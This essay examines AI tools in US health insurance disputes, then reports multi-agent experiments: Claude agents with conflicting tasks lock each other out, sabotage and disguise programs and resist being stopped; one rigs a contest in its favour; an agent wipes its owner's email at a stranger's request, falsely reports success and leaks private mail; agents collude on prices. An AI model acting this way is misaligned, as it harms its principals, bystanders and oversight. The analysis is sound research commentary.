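Software is good at catching such gaps. Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, says its tool cut refusals due to missing information by 68% and appeals by 88% in a pilot at Cleveland Clinic. Newer systems are also meant to settle medical disagreements during the visit. In the institute's example, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy. The system replies that the usual standard is 12, which the insurer could approve at once, and lists the evidence needed for more. The patient may start treatment sooner as a result. But if the doctor accepts 12 sessions to save time, the patient has no refusal to appeal and may never learn that the doctor first wanted 18.

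When the two sides do not settle, each cycle of request and review costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the hospital $20 to $30. AI can make a cycle cheaper for the side that uses it. But several people at the institute's meeting described "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single request. One healthcare provider complained that "my review queue keeps growing." The institute found no evidence that AI had reduced costs across the whole system.

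Accounts from a closed meeting of interested parties are not evidence of how common bot wars are, but they fit the model in which two sides fight more readily when others bear the costs.

### Refusals that nobody challenges

Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten, according to the Peterson institute. For Medicare Advantage, the private plans in Medicare, it reports that people appeal 12% of refusals and that 82% of those appeals at least partly succeed. Out of every 1,000 refusals in these plans, about 880 are never appealed and about 98 are at least partly overturned.

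People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 82% success rate on appeal does not show that most refusals are wrong. But even if only a tenth of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, 88 of every 1,000 refused patients would lose cover they were entitled to, almost as many as win on appeal.

AI could raise or lower the number of appeals. Mello and colleagues describe tools that learn from an insurer's past behaviour to help hospitals predict which refusals an appeal is likely to overturn. If an insurer nearly always upholds its refusals of a certain operation, the tool will predict that appeals will fail, the hospital will put its effort elsewhere, and the insurer will face fewer appeals whether or not its refusals were justified. Mello's team warns that this gives insurers a perverse incentive to keep refusing. The patient also knows less than the hospital, since nobody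 has to tell her that software rated her case as not worth pursuing.

Ending prior authorisation would also have costs for outsiders. The Peterson institute cites estimates that the practice reduces spending on care and medicines by as much as 5%. Some of that saving comes from avoiding treatment that would not have helped patients, and it holds down premiums for everyone else in the plan. Those members are outside the dispute over one patient's surgery, but their interests often align with the insurer's.

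### The bill afterwards

After the operation, the hospital translates the patient's record into billing codes. Insurers mostly pay a set amount for a hospital stay, based on its *diagnosis-related group*, a category of similar cases. Many groups have several price levels, and a complication or a second illness can move a stay to a higher one.

Coding software can search every note and laboratory result for diagnoses that a human coder would miss. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Blue Cross insurers' analysts, quotes one vendor that promises five dollars back for every dollar spent, from the first day. It also cites a survey of 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024, in which 60% were testing or using AI scribes and 45% were testing or using software that assigns codes by itself.

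Scribes also earn hospitals money, because fuller notes support higher billing codes. The Peterson institute reports that after one group of hospitals adopted a scribe, existing patients' visits billed at the highest level rose by 5% and those at the next level by 7%, which brought in an extra $1,004 per provider each month. The institute estimates that scribes save each physician only about two hours per year.

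Insurers have responded with *downcoding*, in which their own software finds codes that look too high and reduces the payment. PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War* reports that Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, told investors that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis". Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it costs far more than treating a fever. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn downcoding policies after doctors objected and state regulators took an interest. Broad cuts also affect hospitals that never bought the coding tools, and these hospitals tend to be small, rural or independent.

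A higher code can cost the patient money. If she pays 20% of the price of her stay and a complication code raises that price from $20,000 to $26,000, her share rises from $4,000 to $5,200, unless she has already reached her plan's yearly limit. She would benefit if the insurer's software then lowered the code, but only because her share rises and falls with the insurer's.

### Upcoding or overdue correction

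The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents 31 insurance companies that cover more than 100 million people. In September 2026 it estimated that more intensive coding of hospital stays had cost those companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026) reports in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions, meaning illnesses other than the one that brought the patient to hospital. The $942 million comes to less than $5 per insured person per year, too little for most people to notice in a premium.

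The association bases its argument on a mismatch between diagnoses and treatment. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, hospitals recorded 55% more partial blockages of the intestine at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, and 33% more cases of excess acid in the body. Diagnoses of anaemia did not lead to more blood transfusions, a common treatment. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, concluded that AI is finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

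An earlier study by Wennberg and colleagues, published in March 2026, estimated what insurers would have paid for stays that could fall into a higher or lower price level if the share of complex stays had remained as it was in 2022 and 2023. In a made-up example, half of 100 stays are complex and cost $15,000 each, while the rest cost $10,000, for a total of $1.25 million. If 55 are complex two years later, the total at the same prices is $1.275 million, and the method counts the extra $25,000 as the cost of more intensive coding. The study attributed about a fifth of a 9% rise in hospital spending per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding.

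The calculation is sound only if patients were no sicker than before. To check this, the team looked at anaemia after childbirth and compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis grew by at least 30% with the other hospitals.

| Hospitals | Stays with anaemia coded, spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Stays with a transfusion, spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise in anaemia codes | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
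| Small rise or none | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates in the first group rose by half, although Wennberg and colleagues call them relatively flat. Anaemia codes in that group tripled. It is hard to believe that three times as many women at these hospitals were becoming anaemic, so sicker patients cannot explain much of the increase in codes.

Billing companies instead say their tools correct years of under-documentation, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. If hospitals used to treat anaemia without recording it, better records would also produce more anaemia codes with roughly the same number of transfusions. The insurers' main test can therefore provide evidence against patients being sicker, but it cannot distinguish false diagnoses from real ones that coders used to miss.

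The figures give the billing companies some support. The hospitals with the large rise started at about half the rate of the others, so roughly half of their increase only brought them level with the others, and the rest took them well above. However, choosing hospitals for their growth exaggerates the contrast, because it favours hospitals with an unusually low rate at the start or an unusually high one at the end.

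Patients' charts provide better evidence of wrong codes. One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases it examined met established medical criteria for the diagnosis. But the insurer chose one of the most extreme systems in the country and did the audit itself, so the result isn't representative of hospitals in general.

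Hospitals reject the accusation of widespread overbilling. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls it "unsubstantiated" and says insurers use it as a pretext for cutting payments. *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, published by RACmonitor for billing specialists, criticises the use of transfusions as a measure and says the insurers misunderstand the payment rules. A hospital may report a secondary condition that staff monitored or tested for, even if nobody gave a transfusion, and a second complication often adds nothing to the price once the first has moved the stay to the top payment level. Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, accepted that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought overbilling more likely (quoted in Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost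 BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

The insurers want to pay less, the hospitals want to keep the revenue, and the billing companies want to keep selling software. Evidence from people without a financial stake mostly predates the tools. Wennberg's team cites a study in JAMA Network Open that found payments rising between 2012 and 2016 because hospitals coded more cases as severe, without a matching rise in illness. The federal health department's inspector general found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. Hospitals could clearly do this before generative AI, so any comparison with an earlier year is likely to attribute to the software some growth that would have happened anyway.

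The insurers' March study infers the role of AI from timing and does not compare hospitals that switched on a coding tool with similar hospitals that had not. Insurers told the Peterson institute that coding rose as soon as hospitals activated the tools. That is the right thing to measure, but for published evidence the institute relies on research by the insurers' association. In March, HFMA (2026), the association of healthcare finance managers, reported a larger figure of $2.3 billion, which also relies on the insurers' association's research but covers a different period and includes outpatient care.

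There is fairly good evidence that recorded illness has grown faster than treatment, but nobody has shown how much of the $942 million is due to AI. Even if the hospital's new code is correct, the patient who pays a fifth of her bill pays more for the same operation. Accurate records might still help patients as a group if they direct more money to hospitals that treat sicker people.

### Letters written for the patient

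The appeal-writing tools that KFF describes combine a patient's medical information with plan documents and clinical guidelines. They could help most with the 880 of every 1,000 refusals that nobody challenges. Mello and colleagues say that one reason few people appeal is that they cannot understand insurers' letters, and software can explain a letter and draft a reply within minutes.

Mello and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance disputes, including tools for patients. A high success rate would not prove much, since 82% of Medicare Advantage appeals already succeed. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients who had received a refusal, then count how many in each half got the treatment, including those who never appealed. A tool that persuaded more people to appeal could do a lot of good even if its letters were no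 better than others.

Medical records that a patient uploads to an app may lose the privacy protection they had at the hospital. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to insurers, healthcare providers and the clearinghouses that process their data, but KFF warns that it does not apply to technology companies.

It is less clear whether a tool that drafts a patient's appeal letter gives her a say in the dispute or just adds a third AI system to it. At the first stage of an appeal, the insurer still decides, and its software may process her letter before anyone reads it. At external review, neither the insurer nor the hospital controls the result. A tool that helps her get to external review gives her some real influence, particularly if she has checked the letter and decided for herself what to ask for.

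Appeal tools also mainly deal with refused claims. If the hospital bills for a complication that the patient does not think she had, and the insurer pays, she may have nothing to appeal. She would have to dispute the charge with the hospital, which wrote the record and gains from the billing code.

### What the law covers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows software to help with reviews but lets only a physician or another qualified professional refuse coverage on medical grounds. The software must consider the patient's own medical history, and KFF notes that the insurer must periodically check and revise it. Other states have focused on transparency. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to regulators, providers and each member, while Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. By April 2026, at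 least 25 states had issued guidance based on a model text from the insurance commissioners, which states that existing law still applies when AI supports an insurer's decision.

A patient may get no help from these rules. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law exempts such plans from most state insurance rules. The federal standard that applies instead requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF found no guidance on what that means for AI. The state laws also deal mainly with medical necessity, so they may not cover a refusal made because the plan excludes a treatment. They regulate how insurers review care and don't cover the hospital software that chooses the codes.

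State protections may shrink as well. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protection in place. As of May 2026, KFF considered it an open question whether the insurance rules would be overridden or left in place.

Federal rules on prior authorisation address delay more than AI. One rule requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and plans on the federal insurance marketplace to let doctors' software look up requirements and receive decisions electronically by January 2027. It also sets deadlines of 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others. KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs* reports a proposal to make Medicare Advantage plans answer requests for medicines within 24 or 72 hours. Deadlines directly help patients by limiting how long they wait for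 an insurer's answer. But an insurer can meet a deadline by refusing quickly, and if the hospital then submits a new request, the deadline restarts.

The federal government is also paying for AI review in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required prior authorisation. Under a pilot called WISeR, which began in January 2026, technology companies use AI to help review a limited set of services in six states. Medicare chose services with a high risk of waste, such as some skin substitutes for wounds, and a clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so they have a financial reason to refuse. Medicare can compare these states with others, so the results should be informative if it looks at what happened to patients as well as how much it saved.

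### The reviewer's signature

Many of these rules require a clinician to sign each refusal. The protection this gives patients depends on what the clinician has read.

Suppose a patient's plan covers bowel surgery only after treatment with medicines has failed. The treatment did fail, but the proof is in a letter from another clinic, and the insurer's AI leaves that letter out of its summary of her file. Even a careful reviewer who reads only the summary will confirm the refusal. The reviewer can catch a summary that contradicts itself or misapplies the plan's rule, but not a missing fact. Several systems may stand between the patient and the reviewer, because the insurer's software may be summarising a request that the hospital's software wrote from a scribe's notes.

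Even an accurate summary can influence the decision. Mello and colleagues worry that reviewers will form an early view of the "right" answer if AI has selected the evidence, and that insurers will press them to follow the AI's recommendations. The survey of insurers suggests that patients and doctors would often not know AI had been used. Fewer than a quarter of the companies told providers when they had used it, and only half had a process for deciding when to tell patients.

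Mello's team proposes that insurers should have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess complex requests without a summary or a recommended refusal from AI. The signature would then mean more, because the reviewer could find the letter from the other clinic. The team acknowledges that this would lose much of the time the software saves. An insurer could save more time by letting AI point to pages in the full record, but the reviewer might then read only those pages.

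Lawsuits are testing how much review an insurer must give a claim before refusing it. Patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed batches of refusals that an algorithm had picked out, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. Patients who are refused payment must still appeal or pay for the test themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor brought a similar case against a company that runs employers' health plans, alleging that it rejected claims in bulk without considering them individually. That case, which may not have involved AI, ended in a settlement that included a fund to compensate members.

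Families of older people in Medicare Advantage plans are suing UnitedHealth, saying it used a prediction tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families can argue that software made them instead.

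KFF reported in May 2026 that class actions over algorithmic refusals were still in the courts. If the families win their breach-of-contract claims, other insurers could give their reviewers more time and the full record, or rewrite their plan documents to promise less.

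## AI agents given incompatible tasks on a shared system

Disputes between hospitals' and insurers' software happen inside private companies, so outsiders rarely see how one tool's action leads to the next, but an experiment can record every step. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which three agents had incompatible instructions for the same program.

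In each run, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own machine. A fourth machine held a *backend*, the part of an online service that runs behind the scenes. They told one copy to rewrite this backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, no copy had any information about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the team did 120 runs per model. They based the experiment on behavior they had seen from agents in real use.

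The researchers wrote all three instructions, so no real users had a stake in the result. In a company, the instructions might come from three managers who had not talked to each other. If those managers left their agents to work alone, the managers would be absent principals, and the customers who rely on the service would be bystanders.

### How interference came to look like an attack

When one agent installs its own version of the backend, it removes whatever another agent put there. The other agent then restores its version. Both are following instructions, but each sees somebody repeatedly undoing its work. Every model that Anthropic tested quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose.

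The agents first protected their own work, then sabotaged one another's. They shut one another out of the shared machine, wrote software that kept stopping the others' programs, and disguised their own programs so the others would leave them alone. Each move gave the agent it affected more reason to think it had an enemy.

Private information, in Fearon's sense, was part of the problem, since no agent knew what the others wanted. But the agents could have fixed this more easily than two rival states, because an agent has little to gain from lying about which language its user asked for. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents told each other their goals and realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Their users still wanted the same backend in three different languages.

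One agent running on the model Mythos Preview considered taking away the other agents' access, even though it suspected they might be legitimate. It described this as "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the live service unusable, so the customers' need for a working service became a reason to lock the other agents out.

Anthropic also reported an unplanned case in its June 2026 safety report on a later model, Mythos 5. Several agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty setup sometimes started them in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on requests. They stopped each other's programs and tried to avoid being stopped themselves. Some wrongly blamed a safety filter for the interruptions. A shortage of shared resources was enough to cause the conflict, since nobody had given the agents incompatible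 goals. Anthropic found no other such case in its monitoring and called the behaviour "very rare".

### Four endings

Anthropic sorted the runs of the backend experiment by how they ended.

| Ending | How the fight stops | What this means for the three instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | The winner can carry out its own, and the other two fail |
| Passivity | All but one agent give up | The remaining agent can carry out its own, and the other two fail |
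| Truce | All the agents agree to stand down or to settle in some other way | Depends on the terms |
| Unsettled | The agents are still fighting after four hours | No version is safely in place |

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out, as happened in dozens of runs. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%).

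In some runs with both Mythos models, the truce came after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly. On a live service, customers might already have lost access by the time the agent lifted the lockout.

The company suspects that the older models kept escalating because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. It does not explain why Mythos 5 made peace so reliably. In a LessWrong post about the research, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, the writer wondered whether Anthropic had deliberately trained its models to cooperate. If it had, the 98% may reflect that training more than how capable models behave in general, and another company's model could behave quite differently.

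### The agent that proposed the contest

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which they would compare how well the program performed in each language, and the winner would keep the backend. In the run that Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust agent noted in its reasoning that Rust would probably win and called the contest "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping", or picking the measurements that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded, giving up on what their users had asked for.

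*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they wanted. However, if only one version can run, at least two users lose however the conflict ends. The stronger complaint is that the agents decided which users would lose without asking the users, and used a test that one agent had reason to favour.

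In an invented example, each of three users values getting their preferred language at 90. A random draw is worth an average of 30 to each. If Rust has a 90% chance of winning the contest and the other two languages have 5% each, the contest is worth 81 to the Rust user and 4.5 to each of the others. The total is 90 either way, so the contest only moves value from two users to the third.

A contest could raise the total if all three users cared about performance. But they might have made their choices for reasons that a performance test would not measure. One manager's engineers may only know Go, and another may need the backend to match existing TypeScript code.

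If the only alternative was to keep fighting, the Go agent may have been right to concede, since 4.5 is better than nothing. But it could have stopped and asked. Whoever was in charge of the service might have chosen Go or preferred to keep the old version. The agent gave up its user's claim without finding out how much the claim mattered to the user.

In other truces the agents did ask for a human to intervene. They also removed their harmful code and left notes apologising and explaining the conflict. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Asking for intervention puts a human back in the loop on Baum and Laux's test, because the decision has to wait for someone. That person needs authority over all three instructions, because if each agent asked only its own user, the three managers might repeat their original requests.

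The 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, and Anthropic does not report how many there were of each. The figure therefore measures how often the fighting stopped, which matters most to the customers, but not how often the users got to make the decision.

Training agents to yield more readily would not solve this. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises the open question of how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns. Developers already train some agents to take direction from another agent, which may teach them to defer. An agent that never yields may end up in a turf war, while one that yields too easily may give away its user's interests or join in collusion. Anderson also expects that if training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes in their instructions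 could start conflicts, even between agents meant to cooperate.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* instead recommends rules that the agents cannot renegotiate. These would restrict their permissions, limit their use of shared resources, specify when they must stop and call a human, and require an independent check on whether the finished work is what the user wanted. Putting one agent in charge may not be enough. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, naming one of them chief executive made little difference. The commentary attributes this to the role carrying no power to cancel work or control a budget. An agent or a person with real control could have picked one language before the work began.

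### A queue that almost nobody got through

Agents can also ruin a shared system without treating anyone as an enemy. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

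Asking more often makes sense for a single agent, because it may catch a free place before the others do, but when every agent does it, they flood the system and hardly any requests get through. This is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, since each agent wanted its own jobs accepted and all of them would have gained if they had all asked less often. Even an agent that knew the others meant no harm would still have had a reason to keep asking.

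A bystander would do worst in such a queue. If the queue were for hospital appointments, a patient who asked once would compete with millions of automated requests, and the agents' principals might not know that their software was blocking her.

Anthropic links the flood to copies of one model behaving alike. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. People would probably have varied more, and some might have given up or come back later, which would have reduced the load on the queue.

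The company suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but its success depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. Agents can also use a private channel to collude, as they did in the same company's pricing experiment, where they agreed on minimum prices. A fixed limit on each agent's requests would not depend on the agents' cooperation, and it would leave room for the patient who makes only one request.

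### A staged fight

Anthropic tested only its own models, and acknowledges that agents in real use will probably not all be copies of Claude. Agents from different developers may be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, but they may find it harder to work out what the others are doing.

The researchers also chose the incompatible tasks and gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use and treats the experiment as a stress test. With narrower permissions, the agents could still have overwritten each other's work, but much of the escalation would have been impossible.

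The experiment therefore shows how a fight between such agents can develop once it has started. It does not estimate how often fights start. The accidental case among the maths agents is better evidence that fights can begin without a researcher arranging them, but it is one case in one company's internal traffic. Anthropic published the experiment as a research post without a full paper or code, so other researchers cannot easily repeat it with different models or permissions.

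### When someone else gives the orders

The agents in the backend experiment mostly caused trouble by sticking to their own users' instructions, but an agent can also harm its principal by obeying other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access and file storage, then had twenty AI researchers interact with them over two weeks and try to break them. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. Each agent had an *owner*, who was its principal, and everyone else was a *non-owner*.

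In one case, a non-owner told an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It planned to wipe its whole email setup instead, and did so after the non-owner had approved the plan twice. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. He had to set the account up again by hand, and wrote, "You broke my toy." The owner was an absent principal, and the agent that was supposed to work for him had harmed him by following somebody else's request.

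Another non-owner complained to Ash about a lost message, said he was running out of time, and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine that other people had sent or received. A different agent refused a direct request for a social security number but forwarded the whole email containing it, which also included bank and medical details. The team had invented that owner and his details, but in a real mailbox some of the private information would belong to bystanders who had merely written to the owner and would have no obvious way to find out that it had been shared.

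Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how common they are. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the setup went against the software's security advice not to give strangers direct access to an agent. Still, the cases show that an owner can lose control of an agent without a rival agent's involvement. Shapira and colleagues do not settle who should be held responsible for the damage.

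The study also describes a false alarm in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, thought they were stuck in an endless loop, and shut one down. A person had actually been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The team later set up a similar exchange, and the agents kept it up for about an hour before stopping by themselves.

### Counting fights on Wikipedia

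When researchers counted how often Wikipedia's bots undid each other's work, they made a similar mistake possible on a much larger scale. Volunteers have long used bots, simple programs that follow fixed rules, to fix links and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions over the site's first ten years and measured disagreement by counting *reverts*, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years.

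Bots make far more edits than people, so these averages exaggerate the difference. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted other bots, while about 7.9% of humans' edits reverted other humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that reverts were a small part of what bots did, and that most came from bots that maintained links between language editions. They believed the conflict had ended by the time they wrote, because a central database, Wikidata, took over those links in 2013.

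In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) looked at what the bots were doing and concluded that most of the reverts were routine maintenance. In February 2009, for example, an editor added spaces around a dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. A bot called Xqbot then updated an old page that forwards readers to the article. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the forwarding page again. This returned the page to its earlier state, so it counted as a revert. Both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and neither was trying to undo the other's work.

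In March 2013, after the period that Tsvetkova's team studied, a bot called Addbot removed old links from English Wikipedia that Wikidata had made redundant. Its operator had obtained the community's approval. Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, which by a simple count made this approved cleanup the biggest bot fight on record.

Geiger and Halfaker then classified about 562,000 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages, up to the end of 2016. Link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of them. The median revert came 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. About 1.5% belonged to longer exchanges, a few of them very long. In two of them, each bot reverted the other 41 times.

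These results seem to contradict Tsvetkova and colleagues, who found that bots returned each other's reverts more often than humans did, but the two teams counted returned reverts differently. Tsvetkova's team followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker followed each pair one page at a time. If one bot reverts another on the page about Estonia, and the second reverts the first on the page about Niels Bohr, the revert counts as returned only under Tsvetkova's method. The page-by-page method is a better way to find fights, because two maintenance bots that share thousands of pages will sometimes undo each other's edits by chance.

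Some real disagreements remain. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions, and describes pairs that reverted each other for years without anyone noticing. But years of reverts are weak evidence of conflict, since bots that update links whenever editors rename a page could produce the same pattern.

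Wikipedia had safeguards that the three agents in Anthropic's experiment lacked. On English Wikipedia, a committee has to approve a bot's task before the bot can edit articles. Each approved bot has an operator who must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. If two bots fought over an article, an editor who noticed would know which operators to contact.

Counting reverts made Wikipedia's bots look more hostile than they were. Counting truces can also mislead, by making an outcome look better than it was for the people whose instructions the agents dropped. To identify a conflict, researchers need to know what each agent was trying to do and whether an available agreement would have served both sides better. They also need to find out what happened to people outside the exchange. For example, a rise in messages between a hospital's software and an insurer's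 could mean that the two systems are stuck in a dispute, or that they are supplying forms a clerk used to forget, in which case the patient might get her operation sooner.

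## What happens to people with a weaker agent or none

The three agents that fought over the backend were copies of the same model, so they were equally well equipped. But when people send agents to buy, sell or apply for jobs, one side often has better software. The person with the weaker agent may lose a little on every deal without finding out, and people with no agent may lose too.

### A market with two grades of agent

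Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. Afterwards, the employees met to exchange the goods.

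The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees learned which only after answering a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

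People did better with Opus than with Haiku. Opus completed about two more deals per person. It also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought the same item for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The two price effects almost cancel out. These estimates imply that if both sides of a sale switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by 23 cents. A better agent gets a better price for the person it represents by giving the other person a worse one, so everyone has a reason to upgrade, even if nobody gets better prices once everyone has upgraded. The extra deals may have created some new value, although Opus agents may have made some of them by reaching buyers before Haiku agents did.

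The people with the worse prices did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but a test this small would also miss a real 70% preference for Opus about half the time. People were ranking everything they had bought and sold, and getting a bike they wanted may have mattered more than a few dollars.

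Better instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Some employees asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to make lowball offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on the sale price after adjusting for those sellers' higher asking prices.

The volunteers worked for an AI company and traded cheap goods with colleagues, spending money the company had given them. Anthropic acknowledges that the market was not especially competitive, and that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades. A business dealing with strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, though strangers can look for a better price elsewhere.

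### Overspending and endless haggling

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated a tougher market where nine models took turns buying and selling electronics, cars and property. Both agents in a negotiation knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The team tried five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and stopped each negotiation after 30 rounds.

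To measure the disadvantage of having a weak agent, the team treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. For each pairing, it compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | 1% to 2% more |
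| Strong | Weak | 11.3% to 17.4% | 7% to 14% less |

Sellers with weak agents lost the most. These percentages understate their loss because sellers also have costs to cover. If a seller paid $80 for an item and could have sold it for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. This never happened when the budget was at or above the retail price, so only users with less money were at risk. To test whether agents would walk away, Zhu and colleagues included budgets too small for any sensible deal. Some agents instead kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out.

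Users with large budgets had a different problem, because their agents tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some agents told the seller the budget and then paid more than the retail price. A spending limit on the user's bank card would stop an agent from going over budget, but not from paying too much within the limit.

### What better models have changed

The weakest models in that experiment were already old in 2025, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a supplier had to agree on a quantity and a payment. They told the agents to reject any contract that would lose money, but with the older, cheaper models, at least one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the most advanced ones. The advanced models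 also achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, not counting the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the older ones.

Stronger models still took a larger share from weaker ones made by the same company. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the joint profit when it sold to GPT-5-mini. When the two switched roles, GPT-5-mini kept only 48%.

Among models from different companies, general ability predicted poorly which would gain more. Alibaba's most advanced model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the profit when it sold to the top models from Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when it sold to the Alibaba and OpenAI models. This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, which compared two models from one developer. Even if everyone could afford a top model, some people would have one that regularly got worse deals than the others.

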